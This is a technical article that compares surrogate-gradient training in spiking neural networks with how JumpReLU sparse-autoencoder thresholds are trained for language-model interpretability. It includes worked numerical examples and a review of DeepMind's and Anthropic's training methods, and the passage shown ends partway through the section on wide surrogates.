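# Surrogate gradients from spiking networks and the training of thresholded sparse dictionaries

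## Step functions in spiking networks and in sparse dictionaries

A spiking neural network is an artificial neural network whose units send each other all-or-nothing pulses, called spikes, much as nerve cells do. Engineers build such networks mainly for low-power hardware, because a chip that handles occasional single-bit events moves little data. A sparse autoencoder, or dictionary, is a network with one hidden layer, used to study the internals of language models. It rewrites a model's internal state, a long list of numbers, as a sum of a few learned directions, in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise.

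Spiking networks and sparse dictionaries belong to different research communities, but both compare a number with a threshold and pass something on only if the number is larger. This comparison is a step function, also called the Heaviside function and written H, which equals 0 below the threshold and 1 above it. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. This is a problem because neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each parameter according to the slope of the loss (the number that training is meant to reduce) and leaves the parameter unchanged when that slope is zero.

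Researchers in both fields get around this problem by replacing the true derivative with a substitute. Spiking-network researchers started earlier and have collected much evidence on when the substitute gives misleading gradients, when units permanently stop firing, and how to adjust thresholds. The question here is how much of that evidence applies to sparse dictionaries, especially JumpReLU dictionaries, which learn a separate threshold for each hidden unit.

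### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

The standard spiking unit goes back to 1907, when Louis Lapicque stimulated the nerve of a frog's leg and concluded that it behaved roughly like a circuit with a resistor and a capacitor. Incoming current charges it up and the charge leaks away. Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons from Deep Learning*, write the neuron in discrete time steps as

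U[t] = βU[t−1] + WX[t] − θS[t−1]

S[t] = 1 if U[t] > θ, otherwise 0

U is the membrane potential, the running total inside the neuron. The first term is the leak, which keeps a fraction β of the potential from the previous step. The second is the input X multiplied by a learned weight W. If U exceeds the threshold θ, the neuron emits a spike (S = 1). The last term is the reset, which subtracts θ from the potential on the step after a spike.

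With β = 0.9, W = 0.5, θ = 1 and an input of 1 at every step, the potential climbs from 0.5 to 0.95 to 1.355, so the neuron first fires at step 3. The reset brings the potential down to about 0.72 at step 4, and the neuron fires again at step 5. Raising W to 0.52 changes every potential, but the spikes still come at steps 3 and 5, so any loss computed from these two spikes stays the same. The first spike jumps to step 2 only when W passes about 0.526, where the second potential reaches the threshold.

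Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in neural networks, runs straight into this. It multiplies local derivatives along the path from the loss back to each weight. For W at a single time step the product is

dL/dW = (dL/dS) · (dS/dU) · (dU/dW)

The middle factor is the derivative of the step, which is zero when the potential is below or above the threshold and infinite in the improbable case that the two are exactly equal. A single zero factor makes the whole product zero, so no weight upstream of a spike receives a usable gradient. Weights after the last spiking layer can still learn.

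### The surrogate gradient

The surrogate gradient method leaves the forward pass alone, so the neuron still emits a 0 or a 1. In the backward pass it replaces dS/dU with a finite bump around the threshold. Zenke and Ganguli (2017), in *SuperSpike*, used the formula

dS/dU ← 1 / (1 + k|U − θ|)²

where k sets how sharply the bump falls off. With k = 10, the neuron above gets a factor of 0.44 at step 2, where its potential of 0.95 just misses the threshold, and only 0.03 at step 1, where the potential is 0.5. In effect the learning rule treats a near miss as something a small change of weight could have altered, and mostly ignores a wide one.

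The surrogate gradient differs from the gradient of the real loss. Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, show this with a small classifier that has two input, two hidden and two output units. They moved its hidden weights along a straight line from their random starting values to their trained values and recorded the loss. The real loss stayed flat between sudden drops, while the surrogate gradient stayed non-zero along the path. They describe the surrogate gradient as the gradient of a "virtual" smooth loss, which training follows but never computes. Most of the disagreement is about how far the surrogate can diverge from the real loss, which later sections discuss.

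Substitute derivatives for spikes were in use before they were called surrogate gradients. SpikeProp, the 2002 method that first trained multi-layer spiking networks by backpropagation, avoided the step by differentiating the time at which a neuron fires, so it had nothing to differentiate for a neuron that never fired. In 2011 Bohte put a substitute derivative on the membrane potential, but it vanished below the threshold, so hidden units that began silent could not learn. Zenke and Ganguli used a bump-shaped derivative with a tail below the threshold, and their rule could train networks whose hidden units were completely silent at the start.

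Work on surrogate gradients then sped up. In 2018, Shrestha and Orchard released SLAYER, with PyTorch code, and Bellec and colleagues trained recurrent spiking networks that performed about as well as LSTMs, the conventional recurrent networks of the time. Eshraghian and colleagues credit Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke with coining the term "surrogate gradient" in 2019, but it already appears in the abstract of the 2017 SuperSpike paper. The 2019 article brought methods that had developed separately into a common framework. Because surrogate derivatives of many different shapes had been used successfully, Neftci and colleagues doubted that the exact shape was crucial, though they acknowledged that nobody had yet compared the shapes systematically.

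A theoretical basis came later, in *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024), which derives surrogate gradients for networks whose neurons fire at random, with a probability that rises with the membrane potential. In these networks, the correct surrogate derivative is the derivative of the firing probability with respect to the membrane potential. The networks people usually train are deterministic, and for those the justification is still mostly that surrogate gradients work in practice.

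*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) calls surrogate gradients the dominant way to train large spiking networks and credits them with reaching ImageNet-class benchmarks. *Beyond Rate Coding* (2025) still uses a bump of the same form as the 2017 formula, with k = 100. *NeuronSpark* (2026) describes a 1.16-billion-parameter spiking language model trained with the derivative of a sigmoid (a smooth S-shaped curve) as its surrogate.

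Machine learning researchers outside the spiking field call surrogate gradient methods straight-through estimators. In Hinton's original version, the backward pass ignores the step, which is equivalent to using a substitute derivative of 1 everywhere. Papers on sparse dictionaries also use the term "straight-through estimator", so their connection to surrogate gradients is easy to miss.

### Why researchers train sparse autoencoders

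Most single neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, so studying them one at a time explains little about the model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, therefore look for better units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the working hypothesis that a model's activations are approximately sums of many feature directions, with only a few present on any one input. If that is right, a dictionary could recover the directions. Researchers could then use them to trace how a model reaches an output, or to steer it by adding or removing a direction.

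The mathematics of sparse autoencoders comes from sparse coding. In the 1990s Olshausen and Field broke natural images down into sparse sums of learned elements and found that these resembled the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex. Classical sparse coding methods solve a new optimisation problem for every signal, which is too slow at the scale of a language model. A sparse autoencoder replaces this optimisation with an encoder that predicts the coefficients in one pass.

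Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give the form that matters most here. Let x be an activation vector taken from the language model. Then

z = W_enc x + b_enc (encoder)

f = σ(z) (activation function)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec (decoder)

Each entry of z is the pre-activation of one latent, meaning one hidden unit together with its encoder weights, its threshold and its direction in the decoder. There are far more latents than entries in x. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. The loss adds two terms:

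L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The training loss is the sum of the reconstruction error and an L0 penalty. The L0 penalty adds a fixed amount λ for every active latent, so it is λ times a sum of step functions, one H(zᵢ − θᵢ) per latent. Earlier dictionaries used an L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' values, which has a usable slope. But the L1 penalty grows with the size of each latent, so it shrinks the values that the decoder needs for an accurate reconstruction.

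For the activation function σ they use JumpReLU:

JumpReLU(z) = z · H(z − θ)

A pre-activation above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything below it becomes zero. The older ReLU function zeroes only negative numbers. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is high when its feature is present, and low but often slightly positive when the feature is absent. ReLU keeps these small false positives. Lowering the encoder's bias removes them but also makes every genuine value too small. A separate threshold removes them without changing the genuine values. The formula is still used in Google's Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries and in the dictionaries for the Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

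### One latent and three inputs

The difficulty with the threshold appears even in the smallest possible dictionary. Suppose the activation is a single number, the one latent has encoder and decoder weights of 1 and no biases, and λ = 0.1. The three inputs are 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5. The latent reconstructs an input perfectly when active and outputs zero otherwise. The loss, summed over the three inputs, depends on θ as follows.

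| Threshold θ | Inputs that activate the latent | Squared error | L0 penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.7 and 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 to 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| above 1.5 | none | 2.78 | 0 | 2.78 |

Suppose training has reached θ = 0.8, where the loss is 0.63. A threshold of 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.24, but moving θ slightly, to 0.79 or 0.81, doesn't change it. The gradient is therefore zero, and θ stays at 0.8. The same is true in every other row. With more inputs, the loss would have more and smaller steps, but it would still be flat between jumps. The loss averaged over the whole data distribution can still slope smoothly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use this fact to estimate the threshold's gradient.

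The encoder weight does not have this problem. If it is 0.9 instead of 1 and θ is 0.5, the inputs 0.7 and 1.5 still activate the latent, but the reconstruction is 10% too small. The ordinary chain rule then gives the weight a gradient of about −0.55 without a surrogate derivative, so gradient descent raises the weight.

### How the two systems correspond

| Spiking network | Sparse dictionary | Where the match is loose |
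|---|---|---|
| Membrane potential U | Pre-activation z | U carries over from earlier time steps |
| Firing threshold | Threshold θ of a latent | Spiking networks often fix theirs in advance |
| Spike (S = 1) | Active latent (f > 0) | An active latent also has a size |
| Firing rate | Activation frequency | A rate counts time steps, a frequency counts inputs |
| Penalty on the number of spikes | L0 penalty | Spiking networks use theirs chiefly to save energy |
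| Neuron that never fires | Dead latent | Studies use different cutoffs |
| Width of the surrogate's bump | Bandwidth ε | The bump may act on all weights or on thresholds alone |

As the example has just shown, the two cases differ most in what can be trained without a surrogate. In a spiking network, no hidden weight can be, whereas in a JumpReLU dictionary everything except the thresholds can, because the slope of z · H(z − θ) with respect to z is 1 wherever the latent is active. The L0 penalty, however, sends no gradient to the encoder or the decoder. Rajamanoharan and colleagues accept this, so in their method those weights learn only to reconstruct, and only the thresholds are trained for sparsity. A surrogate is therefore optional for most of a dictionary's parameters, and anyone who uses one there has to show that it helps.

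Spiking networks and sparse dictionaries also differ in depth. In a spiking network with several hidden layers, the error signal passes through one surrogate per layer, so the surrogates' errors can multiply. Neftci and colleagues expected trouble in deeper networks, both from vanishing gradients and from the bias that surrogates introduce into learning. A dictionary usually has a single thresholded layer. A cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the autoencoder, has latents at every layer of a language model. But even there, each latent's input comes from the model's own activations during training, so the gradient crosses only one step function on its way to any encoder weight.

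A dictionary also has no time steps and no reset. It processes each activation vector independently, so spiking results that depend on memory or spike timing have no counterpart in it. In a spiking neuron, the gradient passes backwards through the time steps and is multiplied by the leak factor β at each one. With β = 0.9, about 12% remains after twenty steps. The reset contains a second step function, which practitioners usually exclude from the backward pass because a surrogate there makes networks perform worse, according to Eshraghian and colleagues.

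Spiking networks and sparse dictionaries also differ in their inputs. The gradient of a weight includes the input to that weight as a factor. In a spiking layer that input is often a spike, so a weight that receives no spike gets no update, even with a surrogate gradient. A dictionary trained on a language model receives dense activation vectors, with almost no entries exactly zero, so a surrogate that is nonzero for an inactive latent updates nearly all of its encoder weights. This difference does not always hold, because spiking networks can also take continuous values at their first layer.

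The outputs also differ. A spike is 0 or 1, while a JumpReLU latent jumps from 0 to θ and then grows with its input. But Intel's second-generation Loihi chip supports spikes of different sizes, and two groups have built dictionaries with all-or-nothing latents. These dictionaries are closer to spiking practice than anything else in the dictionary literature.

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, set every active latent to 1 and trained through the step with a sigmoid-based straight-through estimator. They worked mainly with transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, on the small language models SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-1.7B. The average latent became easier to interpret, but reconstruction got worse. The binary version also produced latents that fired extremely often, the most active on more than half of all tokens, while no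 latent in the ordinary version fired on more than 10%. These high-frequency latents were mostly uninterpretable, and when they weighted the interpretability scores by how often each latent fires, the ordinary coders scored slightly better. They guess that the information once held in weak activations had moved elsewhere.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) report the opposite on that point in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They found no overactive latents, and their latents were more interpretable than those of any other method they compared. However, their training penalizes entropy across each batch, which directly lowers activation frequencies, and they scored interpretability with their own procedure. The two results therefore do not settle whether binary latents themselves cause the problem. Their surrogate gradient, which is passed to the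 encoder weights, is the derivative of a sigmoid. *NeuronSpark* uses the same formula with a sharpness of 4 instead of 1. Their threshold is fixed at zero, so the experiment provides no evidence about learning a threshold.

Finally, the two fields measure success differently. Spiking-network studies mostly report accuracy on a task such as classifying images or sounds. Researchers judge a dictionary by how well it reconstructs activations at a given L0, whether the language model still works when the reconstruction replaces the original, and whether people or other models can explain what the latents respond to. A dictionary that scores better on one of these measures does not always score better on the others. Barez and colleagues note that better reconstruction at equal sparsity does not reliably improve performance in later uses. A surrogate that raises a spiking classifier's accuracy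 by two points could leave a dictionary's latents no clearer, or make them less clear.

### What kind of evidence each claim has

No study appears to have tested a finding about surrogate gradients in spiking networks on a language-model dictionary, so the comparison here is largely new. *Dictionary Learning with Accumulator Neurons* (2022) used spiking neurons to learn a sparse dictionary of small images, and found that switching from continuous to spiking units left the learning largely unaffected. That is encouraging for sparse coding with spikes, but it has little bearing on how to train a threshold inside an autoencoder. The estimators in the two binary dictionaries come from work on straight-through estimators and binary neural networks.

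We therefore need to state what kind of support each claim about dictionaries has as it comes up. A *measured result* comes from training dictionaries and recording what happened, as with the busy latents of Quirke and colleagues. A *derivation* follows from the formulas alone, as the flat steps in the example do, although it may leave open how much the effect matters in practice. An *analogy* applies a finding from spiking networks to dictionaries, based on the table above, and remains a proposal until somebody tests it.

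## The case for a narrow gradient estimate used only on the thresholds

Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind train each threshold θ using the slope of the expected loss, which is the loss averaged over all the activations the language model produces. They estimate this slope from the few examples very close to the threshold. They train every other parameter with its ordinary gradient.

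The appeal of this approach is that it substitutes a derivative only where one is missing, and that the substitute approximates a definite quantity.

### Why the expected loss has a slope

Suppose the inputs to the one-latent dictionary from the earlier example, with λ = 0.1, come from a continuous distribution instead of being just 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5. If θ rises by a tiny amount δ, inputs above θ + δ still activate the latent and inputs below θ still don't, so their losses stay the same. Inputs between θ and θ + δ no longer activate it, so each of them adds about θ² in squared error and removes the penalty of 0.1.

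The share of inputs in this gap is about p(θ)·δ, where p(θ) is the probability density of the pre-activations at θ, a measure of how tightly they cluster there. The expected loss therefore changes by (θ² − 0.1)·p(θ)·δ, and its slope is (θ² − 0.1)·p(θ).

At θ = 0.8, where gradient descent got stuck before, the slope is 0.54·p(0.8). This is positive as long as some inputs fall near 0.8, so gradient descent lowers the threshold. If there are inputs near each value θ passes through, θ keeps falling until θ² = 0.1, or θ ≈ 0.32, where reconstructing a borderline input reduces the error by exactly the amount of the penalty.

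The same argument works when many latents are active at once. Let r be the reconstruction error x − x̂ with our latent active, and let d be its decoder direction. Switching the latent off at its threshold removes θd from the reconstruction, so the error becomes r + θd, and the squared error grows by

‖r + θd‖² − ‖r‖² = 2θ d·(r + ½θd)

The expression in brackets is the error that remains when the latent contributes half its value. Rajamanoharan and colleagues arrive at the same result by setting H(0) = ½, so that a latent exactly at its threshold counts as half active. With this convention they write the increase as I = 2θ d·(x − x̂), and the slope of the expected loss is

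∂E[L]/∂θ = (E[I | z = θ] − λ) · p(θ)

E[I | z = θ] is the average increase in squared error from switching the latent off on examples where it is only just active. This increase depends on how much of the remaining error points in the latent's direction. If other latents already reconstruct that part of the activation, switching this one off adds little error and may even reduce it. Subtracting λ, the penalty saved, gives the average net change in loss from losing one borderline activation. Multiplying by the density p(θ) gives the rate at which the loss changes with θ, since the density determines how many examples cross the threshold when θ moves. If no pre-activations fall near the threshold, moving it changes nothing and the gradient is zero.

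Averaging also smooths the step in the 2024 theory of surrogate gradients for spiking networks, but the randomness there comes from the neurons' firing. In a dictionary, every latent is deterministic and the randomness comes from the data.

The idea has a precedent in finance. Some options pay a fixed sum if a share price ends above a set level and nothing otherwise. The expected payoff still varies smoothly with market conditions, and traders need its derivatives to manage risk. *Kernel Estimation of the Greeks for Options with Discontinuous Payoffs* extends a standard simulation method for computing these derivatives to payoffs that jump in this way.

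### How the substitute derivatives estimate the slope

The formula requires the density at θ and the average of I at θ, but a batch of training data almost never contains an example exactly at the threshold. Kernel density estimation, a standard statistical technique, uses nearby examples instead. It estimates the density at a point by counting the samples in a window of width ε around that point and dividing by Nε, where N is the total number of samples.

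Rajamanoharan and colleagues build this calculation into the backward pass with two substitute derivatives, which they call pseudo-derivatives:

∂JumpReLU(z)/∂θ ← −(θ/ε) · K((z − θ)/ε)

∂H(z − θ)/∂θ ← −(1/ε) · K((z − θ)/ε)

The kernel K equals 1 when z is within ε/2 of the threshold and 0 otherwise, though smoother shapes gave similar results. The gradient estimates have minus signs because raising a threshold can only switch latents off. The estimate for JumpReLU has an extra factor of θ because JumpReLU jumps by θ at the threshold, while H jumps by 1.

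Autograd, the software that applies the chain rule during training, does the rest. The derivative of the squared error with respect to the latent's output is −2d·(x − x̂). Multiplying it by the pseudo-derivative of JumpReLU gives I·K/ε. The L0 penalty contributes −λ·K/ε. Averaged over a batch of N examples, the gradient for θ is

(1/Nε) · Σ (I − λ) · K((z − θ)/ε)

and this is the kernel estimate of the slope derived above. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which trains dictionaries on text from single domains, describes it as a local average over the examples whose pre-activations lie near the threshold.

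The result gives the bandwidth ε a meaning that a surrogate's width usually lacks in a deterministic spiking network. A narrower window makes the estimate less biased but noisier. If the window shrinks slowly enough as the data grow, the estimate converges to the true slope. Hinton's original straight-through estimator has no such guarantee. Bengio, Léonard and Courville named that estimator in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013), called it clearly biased, and expected its sign to be right only for a single layer of neurons.

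### One batch by hand

Suppose the one-latent dictionary has θ = 0.8 and λ = 0.1, and a batch contains the five inputs 0.2, 0.4, 0.75, 0.85 and 1.5. With a bandwidth of 0.2, the window runs from 0.7 to 0.9 and contains two of them.

| Pre-activation z | Latent active? | In the window? | Error x − x̂ | I = 2θ(x − x̂) | Contribution I − λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | no | no | 0.2 | 0.32 | none |
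| 0.4 | no | no | 0.4 | 0.64 | none |
| 0.75 | no | yes | 0.75 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| 0.85 | yes | yes | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 1.5 | yes | no | 0 | 0 | none |

The contributions sum to 1.0. Dividing by Nε = 5 × 0.2 = 1 gives a gradient of 1.0, so gradient descent lowers θ. The exact formula gives nearly the same answer. Two of the five inputs fall in the window of width 0.2, so the estimated density is 2 / (5 × 0.2) = 2, and the gradient is (0.8² − 0.1) × 2 = 1.08.

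The inputs 0.75 and 0.85 are almost equally far from the threshold, but 0.75 contributes 1.10 and 0.85 contributes −0.10. The latent is inactive for 0.75, so the whole input remains as error, while it reconstructs 0.85 perfectly. The half-active value of I at the threshold is 0.64, and only the average over both sides, here 0.6, is close to that. Without 0.75 in the batch, the gradient would be negative and θ would move the wrong way.

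Such gaps are normal in practice. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a bandwidth of 0.001 and batches of 4,096, so the expected number of examples in a latent's window is about 4·p(θ) per batch. For a latent with a density of 0.1 at its threshold, about one batch in three would have at least one example in the window.

A member of the DeepMind team acknowledged in replies to the announcement post, *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, that hardly any activations fall in the window, even for the latents that fire most often. According to the replies, the dictionaries still train because each step moves a threshold only slightly, so the noise averages out over many steps. The team tried larger batches and momentum, which averages gradients over recent steps, but neither helped much when the number of training tokens stayed the same. The same person suspected that one bandwidth is too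 narrow for some latents and too wide for others, and would have liked a separate one for each latent, but the team had no reliable way to adjust the bandwidths during training.

### Why the encoder gets no surrogate signal

Rajamanoharan and colleagues defend training only the thresholds for sparsity by comparing this approach to TopK dictionaries, which keep the k largest pre-activations on each input. TopK dictionaries also enforce sparsity through a separate mechanism, and their other parameters are trained only for reconstruction.

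The estimate is also so noisy that, as in the example, a single batch can reverse its sign. Sending it only to θ confines the noise to one number per latent and keeps it out of the thousands of encoder weights that determine what the latent responds to.

The team also tried adding pseudo-derivatives for the other parameters, which, according to the same replies, "didn't work as well as just training the threshold". The replies report this experiment without figures or details of the pseudo-derivatives, so it does not rule out every version of the idea. In *Circuits Updates*, Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) on Anthropic's interpretability team instead let the gradient flow through the estimator to all parameters. The derivation doesn't settle the question either, because changing an encoder weight also moves examples across the threshold, and the DeepMind method omits this part of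 the expected loss's gradient.

### Logarithms and a misplaced ReLU

A JumpReLU threshold must stay positive, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues train log θ and compute θ from it. By the chain rule, the gradient for log θ is θ times the gradient for θ, or 0.8 in the example. A plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01 would lower the threshold from 0.8 to about 0.794. Each step in log θ multiplies θ by a positive factor, so θ can approach zero but never reach it.

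Even so, the window around a very small threshold can extend below zero. The team applies a ReLU before both JumpReLU and the step in the penalty so that negative pre-activations don't affect the estimate. This doesn't change the forward pass, because both functions already output zero for negative inputs.

In the published pseudo-code, however, the ReLU moves negative pre-activations into the window whenever θ is below ε/2. With ε = 0.001 and θ = 0.0004, the window runs from −0.0001 to 0.0009. The ReLU turns a pre-activation of −0.2 into 0, which lies inside the window, so the example influences the threshold when it otherwise would not. Explicitly excluding negative pre-activations from the estimate would avoid this. With the standard settings, this happens only when a threshold falls below half its starting value.

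The pseudo-code also departs from the equations in the L0 penalty, where it passes the latent's output to the step function instead of the pre-activation. A latent just below its threshold outputs zero, which normally lies outside the window, so examples on that side contribute nothing to the penalty's gradient. In the batch above, the gradient would be 1.1 instead of 1.0. Since about half the examples in a window lie below the threshold, the penalty's effect on θ is only about half what λ implies. Anyone comparing λ between two implementations should check which version each uses.

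The other training settings are ordinary. The team scales the activations to a mean squared norm of 1 so that the same ε works across layers and models. Both θ and ε start at 0.001, and ε stays fixed. The team uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size, without momentum and with a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵. The sparsity coefficient λ rises from zero over the first 10,000 steps.

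### The 2024 experiments

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 9B, training each 131,000-latent dictionary on 8 billion tokens. They took activations after layers 9, 20 and 31, from the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer. For comparison, they trained TopK dictionaries and Gated dictionaries, an earlier design of theirs that computes which latents are active separately from how large their values are.

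To measure fidelity, they replaced the model's own activations with the reconstructions and recorded how much worse the model predicted the next token. At equal L0, JumpReLU dictionaries consistently did better than Gated ones and matched or slightly beat TopK.

The comparison with Gated dictionaries is more informative about training. When its two encoder parts share weights, a Gated dictionary computes the same function as a JumpReLU dictionary, so the difference in fidelity must come from how the two learn. Gated dictionaries use an L1 penalty and an auxiliary loss. In the replies, the team member recalled that training JumpReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty also gave worse results, which were not clearly better than those of Gated dictionaries. The gain therefore seems to come from penalising L0 directly, which requires some gradient for the thresholds.

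TopK dictionaries need no such gradient and reconstructed almost as well, so fidelity alone is a weak reason to prefer learned thresholds. The team called JumpReLU "a mild improvement" over the methods of the time, partly because it is more efficient to train. It needs no sorting step to find the largest pre-activations and no auxiliary loss to keep latents from dying.

To compare interpretability, five people rated latents without knowing which of the three dictionary designs each came from. Each person rated one latent from each of 81 dictionaries, 405 in all, answering yes, maybe or no to whether the latent responded mostly to a single thing. The answers were similar for all three designs, but with 135 ratings per design, a difference of ten percentage points could easily have gone undetected.

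A larger automated test used Google's Gemini Flash model to explain 1,000 latents from each of 154 dictionaries and then predict their activations from the explanations. The predictions were slightly more accurate for JumpReLU than for Gated dictionaries. Predictions for a randomly initialised dictionary were much less accurate than for the trained ones but still better than chance, so part of any score on this test is not due to the dictionary's training.

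The clearest drawback was an excess of very frequent latents. JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries both had more latents active on over 10% of tokens than Gated dictionaries, and these latents tended to be harder to interpret. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that they made up less than 0.06% of all latents, even in the least sparse dictionaries. That figure understates their importance, because a dictionary at that limit would have almost 80 such latents, which together would supply about eight or more of the active latents on an average token. When the team instead counted latents active on more than 1% of tokens, Gated dictionaries had as many as JumpReLU ones, and sometimes more.

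All these published results come from one language model. The team reported very similar preliminary results on the Pythia models, without publishing them.

### Later dictionaries that use the method

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) applied the recipe at a much larger scale a month later. Their main set of more than 400 dictionaries has over 30 million latents in total and covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The work took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. They searched over bandwidths at several layers and sites before settling on 0.001 again, so the value had some experimental support beyond the original paper.

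*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) kept the bandwidth, starting threshold, learning rate, batch size and Adam settings for a new set of dictionaries on Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It changed the penalty to target a chosen L0 and to discourage very frequent latents. An aggressive version of this penalty eliminated all latents active on more than 10% of tokens. Both changes rely on the same threshold estimate. A latent's frequency is the average of its step function over a batch, so the pseudo-derivative for H also provides a gradient for frequency. An advantage of estimating the slope of an expected loss is that the same derivation covers other losses that contain steps.

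The method has also spread outside Google. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, the 2026 paper from Alibaba, uses it with ε = 0.001 for dictionaries on the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. He, Wang and colleagues chose JumpReLU based on Google's earlier results, without running a new comparison. Their batches are five times larger than Google's and their learning rate is almost three times higher. The field has not settled on learned thresholds, since two other large collections in their survey of open releases, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope, use TopK.

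Among smaller projects, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) uses the same bandwidth on Llama-3.1-8B, and *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) uses 0.001 for both the bandwidth and the starting threshold. *D-Scope* (2026) trains JumpReLU dictionaries on diffusion transformers, which generate images, and reports that the dictionaries explain between 94% and nearly 100% of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer.

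### How slowly the thresholds move

At least one researcher found the DeepMind version hard to use. Their post, *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, reports that training takes around 2 billion tokens. For roughly the first billion, L0 hardly falls and raising the sparsity coefficient seems to do nothing, so the run looks broken. The post suggests that this is why most practitioners prefer BatchTopK, which the 2024 experiments did not include. It describes one person's experience and shows no training curves for the DeepMind version, but the published settings make a slow start plausible.

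Because Adam rescales gradients, a steady gradient moves a parameter by about one learning rate per step, here 7 × 10⁻⁵. For a threshold to rise a hundredfold from its starting value of 0.001, its logarithm must increase by 4.6. That takes about 66,000 steps, or 270 million tokens, even if every batch pushes it the same way. If only one batch in nine has an example in the window, the average step is a third as large and the same rise takes about 800 million tokens. The hundredfold rise is an assumption, and the encoder weights also change during training, so this calculation shows only that delays of the reported size are possible. Such delays would have mattered little in DeepMind's own runs of 8 billion tokens, but *Multilingual Steering by Design* trained each dictionary on only about 123 million.

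The post also reports no success with the DeepMind version on toy models, small artificial datasets where the true features are known. For *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built from synthetic data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso followed the original procedure but raised both the bandwidth and the starting threshold from 0.001 to 1.0. Their dictionaries performed well, with few dead latents. At least some of the failures on toy models may therefore have occurred because the bandwidth was chosen for normalised language-model activations, which have a very different scale from the toy data.

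## The case for a wide surrogate gradient sent to every parameter

Spiking-network researchers usually replace the derivative of the spike with the surrogate wherever that derivative occurs, as Neftci and colleagues describe. Every weight that feeds a spiking neuron therefore learns through the surrogate, whether or not the network also learns its thresholds.

Anthropic's interpretability team described something similar for JumpReLU dictionaries in January 2025, with a much wider window than DeepMind's. Their recipe seems to train faster and more predictably, but it changes so many things at once that the surrogate may not be the reason it does.

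### A near miss in a spiking neuron

With β = 0.9, W = 0.5, θ = 1 and an input of 1 at every step, the neuron from the first section has a potential of 0.95 at step 2, so it doesn't fire. If the target at that step is a spike and the loss is ½(S − 1)², then dL/dS is −1, since S is 0.

Spyx, a software library for spiking networks, offers a rectangular surrogate that by default is 2 wide and 0.5 high. The potential is only 0.05 below the threshold, so the surrogate derivative is 0.5. The remaining factor, dU/dW, is 1.9, because the weight contributes once at step 2 and again through the 90% of the potential left over from step 1. The gradient is therefore

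−1 × 0.5 × 1.9 = −0.95

With a learning rate of 0.02, gradient descent raises W to 0.519 and the potential to 0.986. The neuron still doesn't fire and the real loss hasn't changed. The next update raises W to 0.538 and the potential to 1.02, and the neuron fires.

An unwanted spike has the opposite effect. If the neuron fires at a potential of 1.02 when the target is 0, dL/dS is +1 and the weight falls. This surrogate covers potentials from 0 to 2, so a potential of 0.3 counts as much as one of 0.95, while a potential of −0.1 gives no update. This method is crude, but according to the Spyx documentation, it trains competitively on SHD, a benchmark of spoken digits.

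DeepMind's rectangular kernel would have exactly this shape with a bandwidth of 2, which is the value Anthropic chose.

### What an encoder can learn from near misses

Applying the spiking practice to a JumpReLU dictionary means adding a substitute derivative for the pre-activation:

∂JumpReLU(z)/∂z ← H(z − θ) + (θ/ε) · K((z − θ)/ε)

The first term is the ordinary slope, 1 when the latent is active and 0 otherwise. The second is DeepMind's pseudo-derivative for the threshold with its sign reversed, because raising a pre-activation slightly has the same effect on whether the latent fires as lowering the threshold. The L0 penalty gets a matching term, (1/ε) · K((z − θ)/ε).

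The best argument for the extra term is that a threshold can't separate two inputs with the same pre-activation. Suppose a latent has θ = 0.8 and encoder weights (1, 0), with λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. A batch contains the inputs A = (0.75, 1) and B = (0.75, −1). Both have a pre-activation of 0.75, so the latent is inactive for both.

For A, the other latents leave an error of 0.75 in this latent's decoder direction, so activating it would help. In the notation of the previous section, I = 2 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 1.2 and I − λ = 1.1. For B, the other latents already overshoot by 0.625 in that direction, so I = −1.0 and I − λ = −1.1. The two contributions cancel, so the threshold's gradient is zero. Lowering the threshold would not help, because it would let in both inputs.

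The encoder's gradient multiplies each contribution by its input before adding them up:

−(1.1·A − 1.1·B) / (2 × 0.2) = (0, −5.5)

A step with a learning rate of 0.01 changes the encoder weights to (1, 0.055). A's pre-activation rises to 0.805 and B's falls to 0.695, so the latent now fires for A but not for B. Without the surrogate term, neither input would have affected the encoder, because the latent was inactive for both.

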